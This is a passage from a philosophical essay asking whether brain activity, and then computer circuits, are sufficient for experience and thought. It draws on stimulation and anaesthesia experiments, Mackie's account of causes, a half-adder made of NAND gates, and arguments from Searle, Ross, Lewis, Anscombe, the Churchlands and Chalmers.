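We call this the sufficient-cause argument. "Sufficient" here means guaranteeing the effect, not containing enough for it, so the argument doesn't rely on the containment principle. If step 1 holds without exception, the conclusion follows from the definition of a sufficient condition. But a sufficient condition need not be a cause. If a kettle whistles only when its water is boiling, the whistling is a sufficient condition for the water to be boiling, but it doesn't cause the boiling. The objector can also ask how anyone knows that step 1 is true.

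### Damage, anaesthesia and missing parts

A stroke at the back of the brain can leave someone blind in half of her field of view, even though her eyes are healthy. An injection of propofol, a common anaesthetic, usually makes a patient unconscious within about a minute. Facts like these show at most what is necessary for experience, though people often cite them as proof that the brain produces the mind. The visual cortex may be necessary for seeing, for example, without its activity being sufficient.

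Even necessary conditions are hard to establish. Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022), in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, point out that anaesthetics act on many parts of the brain at once, so it is hard to tell which change removed the experience. A patient who lies still and remembers nothing afterwards may also have dreamt and forgotten the dream. Owen and Guta (2019), in *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness*, raise a concern from Chalmers that a damaged brain may be a poor guide to a healthy one, because the activity that goes with an experience may depend on how a particular brain is built. But the neuroscientist Christof Koch and his colleagues think studies of brain damage are informative when other evidence agrees, such as the results of stimulating healthy brains.

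Cases where part of the brain is missing can show more clearly that the part is *not* necessary for consciousness. The cerebellum, low at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman with no cerebellum who had come to hospital with dizziness. She had not walked until she was seven, and she was still unsteady. But she could describe her symptoms, and she had a husband and a daughter.

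Whatever brain activity is sufficient for experience can therefore occur in a brain without most of the usual neurons. This counts against the idea that the sheer number of neurons matters. It fits better with Suri's suggestion that two-way signalling matters, because signals in the cerebellum run mostly in one direction. The patient's brain developed without a cerebellum, though, so other parts may have taken over some of its work. Adults who damage theirs mainly have trouble with movement and balance, which suggests that ordinary brains don't need it for experience either. This evidence doesn't rule out that a cerebellum could have experiences of its own.

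### Mackie's fire

To find out whether something is sufficient for consciousness, you have to add it and see whether experience appears. But whatever you add acts together with conditions that are already there. In 1965, the philosopher J. L. Mackie worked out what we mean when we call one condition among many the cause. In his example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since a knocked-over stove could have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because a short circuit in a bare concrete room would not have started a fire.

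Mackie's answer is that the short circuit was a needed part of a sufficient set:

- The short circuit, the flammable material near it, the oxygen in the air and the lack of a working sprinkler were together sufficient for the fire.
- The other members of the set would not have been sufficient without the short circuit.
- Other sets, such as one with the stove in it, would also have been sufficient.

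He called such a cause an INUS condition, from the initials of "an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition".

When researchers pass a current into someone's brain and she sees a flash, the current is like the short circuit. It isn't necessary for seeing a flash, because pressing on a closed eye can also produce one, and it isn't sufficient, because the same current in a dead brain produces no flash. At best, the current and the rest of a living, awake brain are sufficient together.

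An objector can reply that the set of sufficient conditions might include a soul. If every living, awake brain comes with a soul, then a soul is present in every experiment. Researchers can test whether a fire needs oxygen by pumping the air out, but they can't remove a soul and apply the current again. A physicalist can fairly answer that we have no reason to add a condition nobody can detect, though this argument rests on simplicity rather than on the experiment. And if a law of nature gives every such brain a soul, then the brain is still sufficient for experience, given that law.

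### Flashes without light

In 1968, Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin implanted electrodes over the visual cortex of a blind woman, who saw spots of light, called phosphenes, when they switched on the current. *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* reviews later work by William Dobelle and others, in which phosphenes appeared as soon as stimulation began and disappeared as soon as it ended.

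Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues (2021), in *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*, tested this much more carefully. Their volunteer was a 57-year-old woman who had seen no light for 16 years. For six months, she had a grid of 96 needle-like electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, in her right visual cortex. Currents through 88 of them reliably gave her phosphenes, and the average current needed was about 67 millionths of an amp.

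Like many blind people, she also saw flashes without stimulation, so the team had to show that she could tell these from the flashes they produced. They played a tone on every trial and then either stimulated her brain or did nothing. She reported a flash on 947 of 1,000 trials with stimulation and on 23 of 500 without it. If she had been guessing from the tone, the two rates would have been about the same.

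What she saw also depended on where and how the team stimulated her. The phosphenes appeared to the left of centre, as expected from standard maps of the visual cortex. A stronger current made them brighter, and using more electrodes at once made them both bigger and brighter. She could recognise letters when the team used some patterns of electrodes. So a person can have a visual experience without light or working eyes, and researchers can control some of its features by adjusting the stimulation.

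The team stimulated through one electrode ten times in exactly the same way. Each stimulation increased firing in the neurons around the electrode, but she saw a flash only on the last four, so this extra firing was not sufficient for a flash. She reported seeing something in about 75% of all the trials in which stimulation raised the recorded activity. In some trials with several electrodes, she still saw something faint even though the neurons at every electrode fired less.

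The missing factor could have been one of many physical things, such as her attention, the state of the rest of the cortex, or neurons too far from the electrode to record, though a dualist could say that it was not in the brain. In 2025, Fabrizio Grani and colleagues reported on two more blind volunteers. Xing Chen of the University of Pittsburgh says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Electrodes capable of evoking vision and adapting in real time are implanted* (2025) that nearby neurons were consistently more active when the volunteers saw a phosphene than when they didn't. In one volunteer, the activity also varied with how bright the phosphene looked. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that some of the apparent chance in these experiments comes from differences in the brain that a cruder measurement would miss.

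### Waking anaesthetised monkeys

A flash is one experience in someone already awake. Researchers have also tried to wake anaesthetised animals by stimulating the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with most of the cortex. *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex* (Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on two macaques kept under steady anaesthesia for at least two hours with propofol or the gas isoflurane. The researchers then stimulated in and around the central lateral nucleus, one part of the thalamus, and scored how awake the animals looked.

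Over 261 blocks of stimulation, the animals looked more awake during the current than before or after it. When it worked well, they opened their eyes, blinked, reached out with their arms and pulled away when someone pinched a toe. They did this within two or three seconds, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Researchers wake monkeys by stimulating ‘engine’ of consciousness in brain* (2020). At the sites where stimulation worked, only 50 pulses a second reliably roused the animals, and even at that frequency only 55 of 226 blocks clearly roused them. In those blocks, the electrodes tended to be closest to the middle of the nucleus.

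The team also recorded from the cortex. Under anaesthesia, neurons in its deep layers fired less than in waking animals, and activity was less coordinated across layers and areas. Effective stimulation partly restored both the firing and the coordination.

Other groups have had similar results. In *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues (2022) switched arousal on and off in anaesthetised monkeys by stimulating the central thalamus. *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* notes that stimulating a control site elsewhere in the thalamus did not affect the animals' behaviour. In *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, stimulation at 180 pulses a second woke monkeys, but their brain activity only partly returned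 to normal.

These experiments don't show that the thalamus is sufficient for consciousness. The current worked in brains that had an intact cortex and had been awake that morning, so it is again one necessary part of a larger set of conditions. The same current can even have the opposite effect when the brain is in a different state. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a review of this research, describes an awake primate in which stimulating the central lateral nucleus at certain frequencies disturbed consciousness, much like an absence seizure, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds.

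A second difficulty is that the monkeys couldn't say what they felt, if anything. Opening their eyes doesn't prove they had experiences, since some patients with severe brain damage open their eyes every morning and show no other sign of awareness. The monkeys did much more than that, and their cortex behaved more like a waking one, so it is reasonable to think they had experiences. But that inference relies on their resemblance to us, and we know that brains like ours go with experience because people can tell us.

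### Neural correlates and three kinds of sufficiency

Neuroscientists are looking for the neural correlate of consciousness, which they usually define as the smallest set of neural events that are jointly sufficient for an experience. Without the word "smallest", the whole nervous system would qualify. The definition leaves out activity that only keeps the relevant neurons working, such as the brainstem signals that control breathing.

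Owen and Guta start from a more careful definition that Chalmers gave in 2000, in which each state of the neural system is sufficient for a matching state of consciousness "under conditions C". These conditions play the same role as the oxygen and the flammable material in Mackie's fire. Chalmers deliberately did not say that the neural state is necessary. You might see a face today when one group of neurons fires, lose those neurons, and see the face next year when another group fires. Scientists should find out whether that happens, so a definition shouldn't rule it out.

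Owen and Guta then ask which kind of sufficiency the definition should mention. They consider metaphysical sufficiency, what they call physical sufficiency (roughly our lawful sufficiency), and logical sufficiency. One thing is logically sufficient for another if having the first without the second would be a contradiction. For example, being a bachelor is logically sufficient for being unmarried.

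If neural states were logically sufficient for experiences, researchers could in principle work out what you feel from a brain scan by reasoning alone, but they have to ask you. If the definition of a neural correlate required metaphysical sufficiency, nobody could claim to have found one without first showing that zombies are impossible. Owen and Guta therefore choose physical sufficiency.

Their weakest argument is that if a neural state were metaphysically sufficient for pain, the definition would settle in advance that this state couldn't occur with some other experience instead. But lawful sufficiency rules that out too, at least in the actual world and under the same conditions. With either kind of sufficiency, researchers still have to discover which experience goes with which state. The better argument is that a search for neural correlates shouldn't depend on the outcome of the dispute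 between dualists and physicalists. For the definition to be neutral between them, "laws of nature" must include any basic laws that link brains to experiences, as well as the laws of physics.

Much about "conditions C" is also unknown. Owen and Guta mention brain organoids, clumps of up to several million neurons grown from human stem cells. Organoids have some of the structure of a brain, but no body and no senses. We can't tell whether they feel anything, because nobody knows which of the missing features are among the sufficient conditions.

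### A test of two theories

Two theories disagree about which parts of the brain the smallest sufficient set includes. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt so far to decide between them. Supporters of both theories helped design the study and, with neutral researchers, wrote down in advance what each theory predicted and what would count as a failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

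According to global neuronal workspace theory, you become conscious of something when the brain suddenly amplifies the information and broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself as a single whole, and the network most likely to have enough of this power is towards the back of the cortex.

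The 256 participants looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured blood flow in 120 people and magnetic fields outside the head in 102. The other 34 were patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. Varying the durations allowed a direct comparison of the two theories. According to integrated information theory, activity at the back of the brain should last as long as the picture does. According to workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex should show a short burst of activity when the picture appears and another when it disappears.

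Both theories got some things right. In the patients with electrodes, a computer could tell from activity at the back of the brain whether someone was looking at a face or an object, with more than 95% accuracy. Its accuracy was about 70% when it used activity in the prefrontal cortex. Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture was shown, although only 25 of 657 electrodes there recorded it.

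But each theory also failed an important test. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pair of bursts that the workspace theory predicted, and the researchers usually could not tell from prefrontal activity which way a face was turned, though people see this clearly. Integrated information theory predicted that the areas at the back of the brain that respond to faces and objects would stay synchronised with the early visual areas for as long as the picture lasted, but they did not. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test both in monkeys and mice.

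The study alone provides little evidence about sufficiency, because the researchers recorded brain activity without changing it. You could also tell from the cells of someone's retina whether she was looking at a face, but activity in a retina isn't enough for seeing one. The participants also saw all the pictures clearly, so the study didn't compare brain activity when someone sees a picture with activity when she misses the same picture. Nobody yet knows which neural events make up the smallest sufficient set. The evidence for step 1 of the sufficient-cause argument therefore supports the claim that *some* states of a living human brain always come with experience, but it doesn't establish exactly which ones.

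Chalmers, a co-author, thinks physicalism is false. He can still help look for neural correlates because he thinks a basic law links them to experience.

### Whether the brain transmits consciousness

Some people accept this evidence but deny that the brain produces experience. In a lecture published in 1898, William James argued that the brain might transmit consciousness, as a prism or coloured glass transmits light. The glass colours the light, and breaking it changes what comes through, but the glass doesn't make the light. People today often use the example of a radio. If you damage it, the programme crackles or stops, but the broadcast continues.

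James was right that brain damage and anaesthesia can't decide between the production and transmission views, because both views predict that experience will change or stop. He also pointed out that nobody can explain how a brain produces consciousness, so a defender of production can't object that transmission is mysterious. To decide between the views, we need cases where their predictions differ.

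On one version of the transmission view, the mind has powers and memories of its own, and needs the brain only to receive information from the senses and to move the body. If so, damage to the visual cortex should stop a person from seeing colours but not from imagining them. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a painter who lost his colour vision after a car accident. He could no longer imagine colours either, and he dreamt in black and white. This is what you would expect if imagining a colour also depends on the visual system, and it is a serious problem for this version of the transmission view.

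On another version, the brain is a filter that mostly keeps consciousness out. This version predicts that reducing brain activity should sometimes give people more experience. Its defenders cite brain scans from 2012, in which psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, reduced blood flow in several regions while volunteers had vivid and unusual experiences. The scans supported the prediction, but not decisively, because many neurons work by keeping others quiet, so less activity in one place can free activity in another. Later recordings of the brain's magnetic fields showed that its activity under psilocybin was more varied than usual. The prediction also fails in most other cases. For example, deep anaesthesia reduces brain activity much further, and patients usually report no experience.

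The phosphenes are also hard to reconcile with the comparison of the brain to a radio. Touching a battery to a radio's circuits may produce a crackle, but the crackle comes from the radio, not the broadcast. Fernández and colleagues used a current they controlled to produce an experience of light with a definite place and brightness, and the place depended on which part of the visual cortex they stimulated. Someone who holds the transmission view has to say that the current let through exactly that flash from somewhere else.

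James could hold that consciousness in general comes from outside the brain and that the brain settles every detail of what a living person experiences. No result described here counts against that version, because it predicts the same results as the view that the brain produces experience. The two would differ only about what happens where there is no working brain, for instance after death. But James's version adds a source of consciousness that explains nothing we observe in the living. And if the brain always transmits an experience when it is in a certain state, that state is still lawfully sufficient for the experience.

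### From correlation to cause or identity

Suppose neuroscientists do find the smallest sufficient set, and it goes with experience every time. Kriegel, in *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, lists six possible explanations and matches each with a view about the mind:

| Why the two go together | View it fits |
|---|---|
| The brain process causes the experience | Dualism with a basic law |
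| The experience causes the brain process | A dualism in which the mind acts freely on the brain |
| Something else causes both | Leibniz's view that God set mind and body in step; some quantum theories |
| The brain process constitutes the experience | Physicalism |
| The experience constitutes the brain process | Some forms of idealism and panpsychism |
| Something else constitutes both | Some forms of neutral monism |

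Kriegel uses the example of Tucson, Arizona, to show why we shouldn't just assume the first explanation. Tucson has dry air and an unusually large number of people with asthma. They move there because dry air is supposed to help, not because the air gives them asthma. Correlations can also come from identity. Shoplifting always goes with breaking the law because shoplifting *is* breaking the law, not because it causes lawbreaking.

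Stimulation experiments give us reason to reject the second explanation, at least for phosphenes, because the researchers chose when to switch on the current, and the woman's flashes didn't make them do it. But the experiments don't help us decide between the first and fourth explanations, which matter most here. Switching on the current will produce a flash whether the firing of neurons causes the flash or constitutes it.

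Kriegel considers two ways to tell whether a brain process causes an experience or constitutes it. The first is to check whether the experience comes just after the brain process or at the same moment. A cause usually comes slightly before its effect, whereas water is present at exactly the same time as the H₂O molecules that constitute it. But brain activity is continuous. Suppose one neural state occurs just before a pain and another occurs during it, and both always go with that pain. A dualist can say that the earlier state is the correlate and causes the pain, and a physicalist can say that the later one is the correlate and constitutes it.

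Timing an experience is also hard, because we can only do it by noticing the experience, and noticing takes time. To correct for this delay, we would have to know when the noticing happens. It happens during a brain process if that process constitutes it, and a little later if the process causes it. So before we could use timing to find out whether the process constitutes or causes the noticing, we would already need to know which it does.

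The second way is to look for steps between the brain process and the experience. Striking a match causes a flame through a series of chemical reactions, but there are no steps between H₂O and water. Finding such steps would suggest that the brain process causes the experience. But a dualist like Chalmers thinks the law linking the two is basic, and basic laws don't work through intermediate steps, so dualists of this kind and physicalists both expect to find none.

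Physicalists often say that their view is simpler because it has one kind of thing where dualism has two, but Kriegel doubts that this makes it more likely to be true. He agrees that simplicity can be good evidence in biology. For example, the tailbones of humans and monkeys are more likely to have evolved once in a common ancestor than twice separately, because two independent events are less probable than one of them. But he sees no similar reason why a world with fewer kinds of thing should be more probable.

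I think he is too pessimistic about this. Broad was right to reject entelechies, which nobody has ever isolated, but we already know that experience exists. A physicalist is saying that two things we know about are really one, not discarding something unneeded. She needs an argument for that, such as the exclusion argument, and she can't get it from a brain scan. Kriegel says that he isn't fully persuaded by his own case and that someone may yet think of an experiment that separates the two explanations, though nobody has so far.

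### Which sufficiency the data support

The evidence supports lawful sufficiency. When a living human brain is in the right state, there is experience, and researchers can cause some experiences by changing that state. The exceptions seem to shrink when researchers measure the brain more closely. Someone who thinks God decides case by case whether a brain has an experience would have to add that he decides very regularly, including when researchers change the brain's state.

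No experiment can show metaphysical sufficiency in the same way, because every brain tested so far has been subject to the laws of the actual world. If a basic law links brains to experiences, it was in force during every trial, and researchers can't switch it off to see whether the woman would still have seen her flashes.

This is why people with opposite views can accept the same results. A physicalist says the current changed the firing of neurons and the flash was nothing more than that firing. A dualist says the firing produced the flash under a basic law. A panpsychist says the current rearranged matter that already had some form of experience. All three can accept the sufficient-cause argument's conclusion if "sufficient" means "lawfully sufficient". An objector who denies that neurons can be sufficient for consciousness in that sense is in a much weaker position, because she has to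 explain away the experiments. If she means metaphysical sufficiency, the experiments neither support nor undermine her objection.

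## Whether circuits could be sufficient for thought or experience

If the right activity in a living brain is always enough for experience, would similar activity in another material be enough too? Computer circuits are the obvious case because engineers know exactly what each part does. We can start with thought, which is easier than experience to define by what it does.

### A circuit that adds

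Computer chips consist largely of gates, tiny circuits whose output voltage depends on their input voltages. Engineers usually call a high voltage 1 and a low voltage 0. A NAND gate (short for "not and") has two inputs. Its output is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 in every other case.

Five NAND gates can add two one-digit binary numbers. Binary uses only the digits 0 and 1, so two is 10 and three is 11. Call the inputs A and B, and connect the gates like this:

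1. Gate 1 receives A and B.
2. Gate 2 receives A and the output of gate 1.
3. Gate 3 receives B and the output of gate 1.
4. Gate 4 receives the outputs of gates 2 and 3, and gives the right-hand digit of the answer.
5. Gate 5 receives the output of gate 1 at both its inputs, and gives the left-hand digit.

Suppose A and B are both 1. Gate 1 outputs 0. Gates 2 and 3 each receive a 1 and a 0, so they both output 1. Gate 4 receives two 1s and outputs 0, while gate 5 receives two 0s and outputs 1. The answer is 10, which is two. The circuit gets the other sums right as well:

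| A | B | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Gate 5 (left digit) | Gate 4 (right digit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This circuit is called a half-adder. It can't take in a digit carried from another column, but engineers can combine half-adders into circuits that add much longer numbers.

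No single gate in the circuit adds, since each has only one output digit and so can't show the answer two. The same five gates wired differently wouldn't add, just as the same water molecules can form ice. But anyone who knows the rule for one gate and the wiring can work out the whole table. Adding, if we define it by this table, is therefore weakly emergent, and we can explain it by functional reduction, as we did with wetness.

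If calculating counts as thought whether or not it involves experience, then a circuit that adds is enough for a very simple piece of thought, even though none of its five logic gates can calculate alone. Some philosophers reply that the circuit doesn't really add.

### Whether the circuit adds only because we say so

Searle says that when he thinks that two and two make four, the addition is intrinsic to his mental life. His pocket calculator is only an electronic circuit, and it adds only because people interpret its states as numbers. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he says that being a 0 or a 1 isn't a physical feature like mass, and that people assign these digits to voltages by convention.

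The half-adder shows that he is right about the convention. If we leave the circuit as it is but call the low voltage 1 and the high voltage 0, two high inputs now mean 0 and 0, and the output that used to mean 10 now means 01. Inputs of 0 and 1 give 10, and 1 and 1 give 11, so the circuit now adds the two numbers and then adds one more. The wiring alone doesn't determine which of these sums the circuit is doing.

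Searle argues that the molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern in their movements matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. On the textbook definition of computation, this means the wall is running WordStar. He thinks a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring each state of the program to cause the next. But he argues that physical states would still be symbols only for someone who treats them as symbols.

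A physicalist can agree that we choose the labels for the voltages, but point out that how the wiring works doesn't depend on them. If both inputs are high and you lower one, both outputs will switch, and they would do so even if nobody had ever thought of numbers. The wall is different, because nothing you do to it will reliably make the next letter appear. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, discuss a view of this kind and object that somebody still has to choose which physical differences count as different states, and where the system ends. But a mountain doesn't depend on geographers, even though they also have to choose where it ends.

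The physicalist still has to explain what makes signals in a brain stand for anything, since a brain has no user to interpret them. Suppose an antelope sees two lions go behind a rock, one after the other, and stays away until both have come out. The physicalist can say that certain signals in the antelope's brain stand for lions because lions normally cause them and because they control how the antelope responds to lions. An observer then can't interpret the signals in any way they like, since the antelope's behaviour fits two lions and no other number. This explanation works well for lions, but nobody has a complete account of this kind for thoughts about justice or infinity.

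Even if Searle is right about calculators, his view doesn't support the claim that physical processes can't be sufficient for thought, because he thinks that brains are physical and that people really add.

### Whether anything physical can add

In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, the philosopher James Ross argues that no physical process adds, whether it happens in a circuit or in a brain. He adapts an example from Kripke, who made up an operation called "quus". The result of x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If you had only ever dealt with small numbers, all your answers would fit quus as well as they fit addition. Ross moves the point where the two differ so far away that a machine will wear out before it gets there. He then argues:

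1. When you add, your thinking definitely has the form of addition and not of some rival operation.
2. No physical process definitely has one such form and not a rival one.
3. So your adding is not wholly a physical process.

In his view, a machine adds "the way puppets walk".

One reply is that people only simulate addition too. Ross thinks accepting this would mean giving up logic and mathematics, since an argument is valid only if it definitely has a valid form. He also thinks the reply is self-defeating, because you need a definite idea of adding to deny that you ever really add, and having that idea is already the kind of thinking you are denying.

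A physicalist would do better to reject step 2. A list of past answers fits many rules, but the half-adder's wiring also determines what it would do with each of its four possible pairs of inputs. Ross could reply that it might be following a rule that matches addition only until the year 3000. But then something about its wiring or the laws of nature would have to change its answers in that year, and nothing will.

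This reply is weaker for larger machines. Every real calculator runs out of digits, and its parts eventually fail. If a worn-out calculator gives a wrong answer, we say that it has failed to add, not that it has succeeded at some other operation. To judge this, we need to know what the calculator is for, which we can learn from its designers. For brains, many physicalists appeal to what learning and natural selection have shaped a circuit to do. It isn't clear that this is precise enough to distinguish addition from a rival operation that has never given a different answer.

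Ross has found a real problem, but an immaterial mind doesn't solve it. Kripke's puzzle was about people, and it is just as hard to say what in your past sums, mental images or feelings makes it true that you meant "plus". Ross says the whole function is present in each act of adding. That describes what we would need, but doesn't explain how an immaterial process provides it.

Ross also argues that a physical state couldn't be the complete cause of a definite thought, because an effect is as indefinite as its cause. He compares this to a wavering hand that draws a wavering line, and calls it an application of "nothing comes from nothing". This is the containment principle again, and the example is a poor guide to causes in general, since an unsteady hand shaking a tray of marbles can settle them into neat rows.

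### Causes and reasons

C. S. Lewis objected in *Miracles* (1947) that if nature is all there is, nobody has reason to trust their own thinking. He gave the example of a man who believes that a dog is dangerous. The man may believe this because he has often seen the dog in a muzzle and noticed that messengers avoid the house, or because the dog is black and he has feared black dogs since one bit him as a child. The second explanation discredits his belief. Lewis proposed the rule that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. He then argued that if nature is all there is, such causes explain every thought, including the thought that nature is all there is.

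The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe answered Lewis at an Oxford debating club in February 1948. According to *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011), she agreed that this view of nature was untenable but thought his argument was faulty. She said that the movements of atoms are non-rational, which doesn't make them irrational. We distrust a belief that comes from a childhood fear because we know such fears often lead people astray, but we don't know anything like that about physical causes in general.

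She also warned that "because" has two meanings. It can introduce a cause, as in "the window broke because a stone hit it", or a ground, which shows a claim to be true, as in "this number is even because it ends in 4". A belief can have both a cause and a ground. *Anscombe's concession to Lewis* (2007) quotes her as saying that if a man has good reasons, and they are genuinely his, "his thought is rational, whatever causal statements we make about him". Internet Infidels summarises her main point as doubting Lewis's assumption that a natural causal process can't also be a logical argument.

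In the half-adder, causes and grounds go together. Its left-hand digit is 1 because gate 5 received two 0s, and 10 is the right answer because one and one make two. Engineers chose the wiring so that the causes would lead to the right answers. If the man believes the dog is dangerous because he fears black dogs, his belief is unreasonable because he would have held it however gentle the dog was, not because it has a cause. If his belief comes from seeing the muzzle, he probably wouldn't have held it about a harmless dog, because the owner wouldn't have muzzled it. Both beliefs have physical causes, and a physicalist can explain why only the second is reasonable.

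Lewis rewrote the chapter for a 1960 edition. He no longer called natural causes irrational, and instead asked what connects the grounds for a belief with someone coming to hold it. Smilde reports that Anscombe thought this a real improvement and wrote in 1981 that nobody had yet answered the question. Against her earlier remark, *Anscombe's concession to Lewis* makes the related point that anyone who calls a man's reasons "genuinely his" is already saying something about how they produce and sustain his belief.

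A physicalist therefore needs reasons to be causes. If she is an identity theorist, she can say that having a reason is being in a certain brain state, and that this state causes the belief. But in the half-adder, the voltages cause the output regardless of what numbers they stand for. She needs to explain why it should matter what a brain state is about. Her best answer is that learning and natural selection preserve circuits whose effects suit what their signals stand for, as in the antelope.

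Lewis's answer was that you can't argue from "this way of thinking is useful" to "it leads to truth" without already trusting your reasoning. That is correct, but every argument relies on reasoning, including his. The physicalist only has to show that reasoning could work in a brain, not prove from nothing that reasoning works.

Ross and Lewis both thought that matter couldn't reason, but Lewis allowed that pleasures and pains might belong to nature, and Ross allowed that perception may be physical. Today, many people who doubt that machines could have minds take almost the opposite view. They accept that circuits can calculate but don't believe they could feel anything.

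### Searle on programs and causal powers

Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a BBC radio lecture, attacks the view that anything with the right program must have a mind. If that view were true, he says, a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills would have thoughts and feelings as long as it ran the right program. His argument uses the words "syntax", for the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and "semantics", for what symbols mean. It has four premises:

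1. Brains cause minds.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
3. A computer program is defined entirely by its syntax.
4. Minds have semantic contents. For example, you can think about Kansas City.

Searle concludes from the last three premises that no program is sufficient by itself for a mind. Since brains cause minds, they can't do so only by running a program. He also concludes that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's.

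To support the second premise, he asks you to imagine being locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People pass in more symbols, which are questions, though you don't know that. You follow the rules and pass back symbols that are excellent answers. You would be doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but you still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

Many critics reply that you are only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answers that the room can no more find out what the symbols mean than you can. He says the same about a robot with cameras and limbs, if somebody inside its head handles the symbols without knowing where they come from. But a neuron doesn't know where its signals come from either. Churchland and Churchland (1990) point out in *Could a machine think?*, about a similar example, that no neuron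 in your brain understands English, although your whole brain does. We can't conclude that the room doesn't understand just because the person in it doesn't. To rule out the room, Searle has to rely on the premise that the story was meant to support.

Searle's conclusion about causal powers is much weaker than it sounds. He points out that if a petrol engine drives a car at 75 miles an hour, a diesel engine that does the same needs at least as much power, though it works differently. Likewise, Martians with green slime in their heads could have minds if the slime could do what brains do. Searle calls this conclusion trivial, and it is as trivial as the containment principle when "containing" an effect means only having the power to produce it. It leaves open whether silicon chips have the power to cause a mind.

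The argument also doesn't settle much about experience. The fourth premise is about meaning, and the pain of a throbbing toe isn't obviously about anything. To extend his conclusion to pain, Searle would need to add the premise that running a program is not sufficient for feeling anything. People who think the right program is sufficient would deny that premise.

He appeals here to the point that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. But if you simulate the half-adder on a laptop, you get correct sums. A simulated calculation, unlike a simulated storm, is the real thing. Reasoning seems more like a calculation than a storm, but we can't tell which one experience is like without already having a view about what experience is.

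### The luminous room

The Churchlands say that Searle's second premise begs the question, because the research he attacks is based on the idea that suitably organised symbols *can* produce understanding. They compare his argument with one that somebody might have made against the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
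2. The essential property of light is luminance, or brightness.
3. Forces by themselves are not sufficient for luminance.
4. So electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light.

To support the third step, Maxwell's critic imagines a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, so there should be light, but the room stays pitch black.

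Maxwell's theory was right anyway. The man does produce electromagnetic waves, but he moves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for anyone to see them. The critic trusted how the room looked without knowing enough about light. The Churchlands think Searle makes the same mistake about understanding. A person with a rule book seems to have nothing to do with understanding Chinese, but we don't know enough about understanding to trust that impression.

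This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on the Chinese room story. But the reply doesn't show that programs can produce understanding, and Searle could say the comparison is unfair because electromagnetic waves have physical effects whatever anyone thinks of them, whereas in his view symbols are symbols only because people treat them that way.

The reply is also weaker for experience than for understanding. "Luminance" can mean a property of the waves or the brightness someone sees. Maxwell's theory explains only the property of the waves, just as the physics of heat doesn't explain how heat feels.

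The Churchlands doubted that the step-by-step programs of their day had good prospects. They were more hopeful about machines built more like brains, in which huge numbers of simple units work at the same time. Searle imagined a gymnasium full of people playing the parts of such units, none of whom understands Chinese. The Churchlands answered that it would take at least 10¹⁴ people to imitate a brain, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. If you could organise them all correctly, they said, you should expect the result to think, though you couldn't be certain.

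### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers defends the view that organisation is what matters, although he isn't a physicalist. In his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, he imagines surgeons who replace your neurons one by one with chips. Each chip sends exactly the signals that its neuron would have sent, so you go on speaking and behaving as before. In the end, your head contains a silicon network with the same organisation as your old brain. If that network has no experience, you must have lost yours along the way, and Chalmers considers two ways it could have happened:

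- Your experience disappeared all at once, when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron. It would be very odd if so much depended on one neuron among billions.
- Your experience faded gradually. Halfway through, you might be at a basketball game, saying that the players' shirts are bright red while you experience only a dull pink. You would be alert and rational, but completely wrong about your own experience.

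Chalmers finds both very implausible, so he concludes that you would probably keep your experience throughout. He argues only for lawful sufficiency. In his view, the basic law behind experience depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of.

The chips send the same signals as the neurons, including the signals that control your mouth, so you would say the same things whatever happened to your experience. If you never complain of fading colours, that is therefore no evidence that they haven't faded. Chalmers has to rely on the claim that a rational person couldn't be so wrong about her own experience. We have never met anyone so mistaken, but that is weak support for the claim, because we have never met anyone with a half-silicon brain either. If experience depends on the chemistry of neurons, we should expect it to fade.

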